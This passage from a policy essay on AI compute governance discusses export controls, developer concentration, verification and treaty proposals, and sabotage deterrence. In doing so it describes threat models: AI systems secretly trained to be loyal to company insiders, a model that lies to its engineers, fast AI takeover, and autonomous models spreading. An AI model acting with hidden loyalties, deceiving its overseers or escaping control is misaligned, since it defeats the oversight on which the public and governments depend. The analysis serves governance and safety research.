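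| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% |
| Three leaders at 2%, followers at 0.1% | 6% | 8% |
| Three leaders at 0.5%, followers at 5% | 1.5% | 75% |

The last two rows correspond roughly to the fast and multipolar threat models. Removing followers barely helps if the danger is a sudden jump at the frontier, because the leaders create most of that danger. Keeping followers out is very valuable, however, if the danger is a careless company with last year's capabilities.

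The risk also accumulates over time. If each developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, three developers over ten years carry the same 45% chance of disaster as thirty developers in one year. Keeping the number small only gives more time, which someone has to use to lower the risk at each company.

Export controls also delay rivals more than they remove them. In a hypothetical case, five American and five Chinese developers each run a 2% yearly risk once they reach some dangerous capability. If all ten reach it together, the combined risk in the first year is 18%. If the controls hold the Chinese companies back by eight months, the first-year risk falls to about 13%, then returns to 18% from the second year on. A reduction of five percentage points would be a large benefit, but it comes only once, and eight months is a generous estimate of the delay the controls would cause.

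Even that benefit assumes that American companies behave the same way with or without the controls. They might use a longer lead to slow down and test their models more carefully. They might also build faster, because the controls redistribute chips and may not reduce the total. As long as factories can't keep up with demand, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell in China will probably go to somebody else. The January 2026 licence conditions require that chips for China not take factory capacity away from American customers. Under the fast threat model, giving the leaders more chips could bring the dangerous moment closer.

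A rival short of chips might also cut its safety testing first. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese firms built advanced models despite the controls, in some cases without the safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that companies such as Anthropic prioritise. The controls did not prevent the missing safeguards, though they may not have caused them either.

### More power for the developers that remain

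Keeping frontier compute in a few companies gives a few people control of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could let a small group take over a country, even a democracy. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts would remove that protection.

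Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A president could replace staff with AI systems that obey the president personally, even when an order is illegal. Company insiders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the army or the civil service might adopt it without noticing. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

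Exclusive access is the danger that compute affects most directly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 7 million digital workers in late 2025. Diverting 1% of them would provide 70,000, or between 4,000 and 3 million given the uncertainty in the estimate. Customers probably wouldn't notice, and the digital workers wouldn't leak plans for a coup unless someone had trained them to. The models of 2025 couldn't have planned a coup, but later ones might be able to.

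*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns of a slower version, in which a company that automates its own research gets further ahead of its competitors and so has a reason to keep its best systems to itself. The company could accumulate economic and political power unnoticed, and democratic institutions might then lose control suddenly or gradually.

Chip controls can strengthen a government in the same way. Officials who grant licences decide which companies and countries get the most important input to AI, so they can reward friends and withhold chips from critics. The 30-day window in the AI OVERWATCH Act would modestly limit that power, but only for sales abroad.

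None of this has happened yet, and having many developers wouldn't guarantee a balance of power. With thirty companies instead of three, more executives might be tempted to seize power, and inspectors couldn't watch each company as closely. But if one of only three companies does try, fewer others will have comparable AI to resist it.

### Provoking China

The Cairo Review makes the broadest case against the controls. By May 2025, China had retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The essay argues that either side might attack the other's data centres if it believes the other is about to win the race, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best chips. It also argues that the controls deny Chinese people benefits in medicine and green technology, and block any global agreement on AI safety, which cannot work without China.

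Some of this is speculative, and the essay is too confident that China's leading AI companies have few or no ties to its military. The damage to cooperation is easier to see. Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A government that sees a rival's compute rules as a way to hold it back will be suspicious when that rival proposes limits for everyone's safety.

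The controls also give China a stronger reason to build a complete chip industry of its own. It was already trying before 2022, but Chinese developers would probably buy fewer Huawei chips if they could freely buy Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive made a version of this argument to the Senate, saying that America does best when the world builds its AI on American technology (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He has a financial interest in that view, and senators questioned him at the same hearing about chips that reached China illegally.

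A second supply chain would seriously weaken compute governance, because every measure that starts with counting or tagging chips relies on a few companies making nearly all of them. Chips designed and made entirely in China would need no American licence, and foreign inspectors could count them only with Beijing's consent. Export controls may therefore gain a few months now but weaken influence over Chinese AI later. Supporters reply that the next few years matter most, which is a good answer if dangerous AI arrives by 2030 but not if it takes twenty years.

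### Why the two dangers call for opposite policies

Suppose one American company is a year ahead of everyone else instead of three months. At METR's rate, its AI can handle tasks ten times as long as its rivals' AI can, instead of almost twice as long.

The longer lead could reduce the risk of a fast takeover by AI, because the company could stop for nine months to investigate a model that lies to its engineers and still be ahead when it resumed. But it could also increase the risk of a human takeover. If the company's leaders, or a government that controlled them, decided to use the model against everyone else, nobody would have anything to match it during those nine months.

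To prevent a fast takeover, a government would want few developers, tight secrecy around the weights, and the ability to cut off anyone's chips at short notice. These conflict with the measures it would want in order to prevent a coup: several developers of similar strength, openness about what their models can do, and no single official able to cut off every developer's chips.

The simple risk formula suggests a compromise between many developers and one. Going from thirty developers to three lowers the yearly risk by about 40 percentage points, while going from three to one lowers it by only another four and removes every competitor that could expose or resist an abuse of power. The exact numbers mean little, but the diminishing reductions in risk are a good argument against merging all frontier work into a single project.

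### Safeguards for a small group of developers

Many institutions can use frontier models even if only a few companies can build them. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several independent groups access to the same capabilities, so that a legislature or a court could analyse a suspicious order with AI as good as the president's. They also want governments to buy from more than one developer, which would limit the damage from any one model with a secret loyalty. Sharing access is much safer than sharing weights, since the developer can still block dangerous requests. Sharing access fails if the developer keeps a much better model for itself, so an age limit on the models used for internal research would help here too.

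Companies could also restrict what their leaders can do. Stix and colleagues propose limiting each employee to the access they need, and setting up a team to monitor internal use and a board to approve it. For example, a company might require two people from different departments to approve any internal job that uses more than 1% of its inference compute, and keep a log that nobody can delete. Models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the versions that staff use without the normal safeguards.

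Executives may be able to dismiss an internal board that is supposed to restrain them. Outside auditors would therefore need access to the logs and the models, and a way to report to more than one branch of government. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments offer energy and better security in return for this kind of openness. Such an offer might persuade a company that would fight a mandate. Auditors have no reliable test for a well-hidden loyalty in a model, so they would also need to inspect how the company trained it.

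Countries without frontier chips need a reason to accept the arrangement. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. A piece in *The Cairo Review* predicts "a rude awakening" for anyone who expects China to take such a bargain.

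Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use helped India build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Sharing the products of AI, such as new medicines or a guaranteed amount of access to good models, would spread fewer dangerous capabilities than sharing chips. But if the United States could withdraw access overnight, other countries would have good reason to keep building their own chips, so the offer would need guarantees that the next president couldn't cancel.

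## Governing compute when many states and firms hold it

Export controls may slow the spread of AI chips, but they probably can't stop it. Once many governments and companies have enough hardware to train dangerous models, a limit on one country mostly helps its rivals. Limits would have to apply to all of these governments and companies, and each would want proof that the others were complying.

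### How compute spreads

National data-centre programmes are the most visible reason that more states hold compute. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and the United Arab Emirates announced a one-gigawatt site with OpenAI. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so one such site could make its host a frontier developer. American data centres still hold most of the world's AI chips, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, as Barnett points out. Public projects like these are easy to register, but each one adds a government that would have to agree to any joint limit.

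New chip companies matter less for compute governance if they only design chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but TSMC manufactures them, so inspectors at TSMC's plants could count them along with Nvidia's. A new factory outside the existing supply chain is a much more serious problem, and China is already building its own supply chain.

Resale may be the hardest route to track. Cloud companies replace their AI chips after some years, and a chip that is too slow for them may still suit a start-up or a smuggler. If they resold 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, in lots of 16, more than 12,000 buyers would own them.

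Open-weight releases spread capability without spreading chips. Kembery warned in 2024 that small, hidden and open-weight models could undermine rules designed for huge clusters.

### What governments could undo

Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
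|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Training spreads over many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; an autonomous one spreads |
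| Politics | AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

Hardware is easier to recover than the rest because each chip is in only one place and eventually wears out, so a government that changes its mind can buy chips back, seize them or wait for them to fail. But Barnett also says that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". The rating of "difficult" therefore fits chips in a few hidden buildings better than chips sold to thousands of owners.

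An algorithm doesn't wear out, and once researchers have published it there is nothing to seize. A trained model is even harder to control, because anyone with a copy can use it without understanding how it works. Keeping the model inside the company may not be enough, because training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and the developer itself might secretly extract one from supposedly secure hardware. For a dangerous model that spreads by itself, Barnett mentions a RAND study of desperate measures that might still fail, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses.

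Leaders can reverse most of the political failures by changing their minds, but these failures can cause permanent harm. If states refuse inspections for two years and someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model in that time, agreeing to inspections in the third year won't remove the model. Dependence on AI is harder to reverse, and it links this problem to the gradual threat model because a halt is more disruptive when banks and ministries can't work without AI.

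These ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he works at MIRI, which wants a halt. Only the broad order of the ranking seems right to me, with hardware first, then methods and models.

 

Barnett also warns that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, which is a good reason to start with whatever is hardest to undo.

### A treaty to halt dangerous AI

The most detailed plan for binding many countries comes from the same institute, with Barnett as a co-author. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include nearly every country. It would halt work toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would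 gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two countries alone would probably gain a couple of years.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
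| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Register it, keep it at a declared site and accept monitoring |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Prohibited or monitored |

The ban on large training runs is meant to stop dangerous models before they exist, because controlling who runs them is much harder. Its threshold is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, which leaves some margin for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They call their thresholds best guesses and admit that nobody knows what scale is dangerous. Developers training models in a band below the threshold would have to show inspectors their code and data and use only approved techniques. This would also let officials see how fast algorithms were improving despite the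 restrictions.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The coalition couldn't stop people from running these models, but it could try to prevent large improvements to them by limiting post-training.

With the cluster limit set at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, very few individuals would have to register. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The margin is much smaller for post-training, since the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but they aren't sure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The limit might still have to be lowered to eight chips.

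Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Probably only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips, and two or three companies make most of the memory those chips need. Members could trade chips fairly freely, but selling factory equipment would require the consent of both leading powers. Otherwise a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

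If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP using only about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could do that in under a month. The coalition would therefore restrict research on better algorithms, faster AI chips and training outside monitored sites, while allowing applied research in fields such as medicine. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think verification is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. Restricting research would still be legally difficult in the United States, where courts have never settled whether the government can automatically classify privately developed nuclear ideas.

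The treaty would let people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 these didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is now doubtful, since OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks the company gives them. A treaty signed today would also have to monitor some inference, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

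The treaty's decision-making could also be too slow. Its technical director could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Either government could therefore block the repeated reductions needed as algorithms improve.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that a private company with superintelligence would concentrate power even more. They also say that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

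### How rivals could check each other

A treaty like this would depend on inspections that neither side could easily fool. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start with declarations. Each country would report its large clusters and what it ran on them, and its rival would then check four things:

1. The declared work really took place.
2. That work followed the rules.
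3. The known clusters did no other large jobs.
4. The country has no hidden clusters.

Someone trying to cheat would choose to face the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation at a known site but a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible cheat would build the hidden site, and the overall chance of detection would be close to 30%.

Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

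| Source | What inspectors learn | Secrets at risk | What isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the models, code and data used | Model weights and user data, if the protection fails | Chips that can resist a state |
| Taps on the network | Samples of the data passing between chips | Parts of models and user data | Taps for the fastest connections; ways to analyse the samples |
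| Power and heat sensors | Whether the chips did more work than declared | Models and data, when inspectors rerun declared jobs | Precise methods; the sensors; secure clusters for the reruns |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff report | Trade secrets beyond the violation | Little, though nobody knows how well it would work |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Trade secrets, if questions go too far | Reliable ways to detect lies |
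| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts find | Potentially anything | Little, but other countries may not trust the findings |

Security features in the chips would reveal the most, but they are the hardest to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies that were discovered in 2024. A flaw built into a chip often can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, because the two sides could design them together and add them to existing chips. But close monitoring might require millions of devices, and sensors give only approximate readings.

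The two sides could protect secrets by sharing control of a small computing centre. The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected country would control the room around them and everything that left it. The inspected country could submit a model for testing, and the inspectors would learn little more than whether it passed. Nobody has yet built such a centre for this purpose.

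Methods that rely on people to reveal secret projects could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large secret project would normally have many potential witnesses. A government could have fewer witnesses by using a small, carefully vetted team, and AI that automates research will reduce the number further.

Verification at this scale still wouldn't be enough for the treaty. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months, but 1,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed could break the 10^24 FLOP limit in 29 days. Catching violations involving 16 chips would require much more precise or much more intrusive methods.

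Military sites remain an obstacle, though there is some precedent for disclosing and inspecting them. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under START, a nuclear arms treaty signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years.

A developer can also spread training over many small sites, though this makes training less efficient. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the size at which owners must register a cluster, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Skilled adversaries might disguise that traffic, so intelligence agencies would also have to search. Satellite images would be little help in finding small sites, but Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and checks on each chip's chain of owners could still expose them.

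### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals can't agree on a treaty, they might restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country wouldn't try to dominate the world with AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first through covert cyberattacks and eventually by bombing data centres.

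Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading powers are already in this situation, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want governments to state clearly how they would escalate, let rivals see more of what happens inside data centres and build them far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious flaw, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

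V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the loss from acting. With D = 100 and I = 1, the prize must be worth at least 102 to justify acting if π is 50%, but 910 if π is 10%. A reliable ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting much more attractive. In a race to build AI that can do everything people can, waiting is unsafe because the loser may have no way to retaliate afterwards, and will also suffer if the winner loses control of its AI.

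Sabotage could restore some deterrence, but only if it comes before the rival succeeds, which requires good information about the rival's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that AI projects must then be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not so secure that rival states can't observe and sabotage them. Better protection for model weights, which most other plans call for, could therefore make deterrence less stable.

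*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but shares part of this concern. It argues that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the threat of missiles will be the only deterrent left, which would be dangerously unstable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that deterrence through sabotage would work at all, in a reply titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

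History suggests that sabotage can delay a programme without ending it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme as a precedent, yet North Korea now has nuclear weapons. A project spread over dozens of small data centres is also harder to threaten or sabotage than one enormous data centre, because a state may not even find it.

MIRI's team rates the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a verified halt. This somewhat overstates the difference, since the treaty establishing the halt would also allow forceful action against serious violators as a last resort. The treaty's advantage is that countries would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation, and inspectors could settle some false alarms before anyone attacked.

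### Chip coalitions and defence

The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control the chip supply chain. Without waiting for other countries, they could agree to sell advanced chips only to buyers who accept location checks and inspections. Western countries ran a similar system during the Cold War, when they jointly restricted exports to the Communist bloc. The world's stock of advanced chips is growing so fast that those sold under such rules could make up most of it within two years.

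Barnett suggests that governments limit sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, which would keep the hardware in fewer places. A coalition would be a good way to prevent further dispersal, but it would be a poor substitute for an agreement with China because it couldn't inspect chips that China makes for itself, and its rules for customers wouldn't stop its own members from racing.

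Another option is to accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and prepare for them, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities and stockpiling vaccines. Scher and colleagues think this isn't enough. Attackers may get a useful model before defenders have repaired every important system, and some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may remain much easier to use than to stop. Defences against criminals also might not work against a superintelligence.

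Baker and colleagues expect defence to become necessary, because cheaper chips and better algorithms will eventually give more people access to any given level of AI capability. They see verification partly as a way to learn what the newest models can do while there is still time to prepare. Restricting access delays the spread of these capabilities, and much of its value depends on whether defenders use the delay.

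### What survives dispersal and what must come first

Monitoring chip production still works quite well when many states and firms own chips, because it depends on the number of factories rather than the number of owners. Whistleblower programmes, intelligence work and inspections of the largest clusters also remain useful. Registers of small clusters and limits on training compute become much less reliable as hardware spreads and algorithms improve, and neither can recall a dangerous model once it is on the internet.

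The most urgent step is therefore to test models for catastrophic capabilities before anyone releases their weights, and ideally during training. Governments should also start registering new chips and keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections, since every year of delay adds to the stock of unregistered chips they would have to find later.

Work on verification technology needs to start early. Scher and colleagues think good chip-based monitoring could take two to five years to develop, and leaders can use it in a crisis only if it already exists. A full treaty can come later, because a government that refuses inspections this year may accept them after a frightening accident. In the meantime, the US and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres, most of which the other side's intelligence agencies have probably found already.
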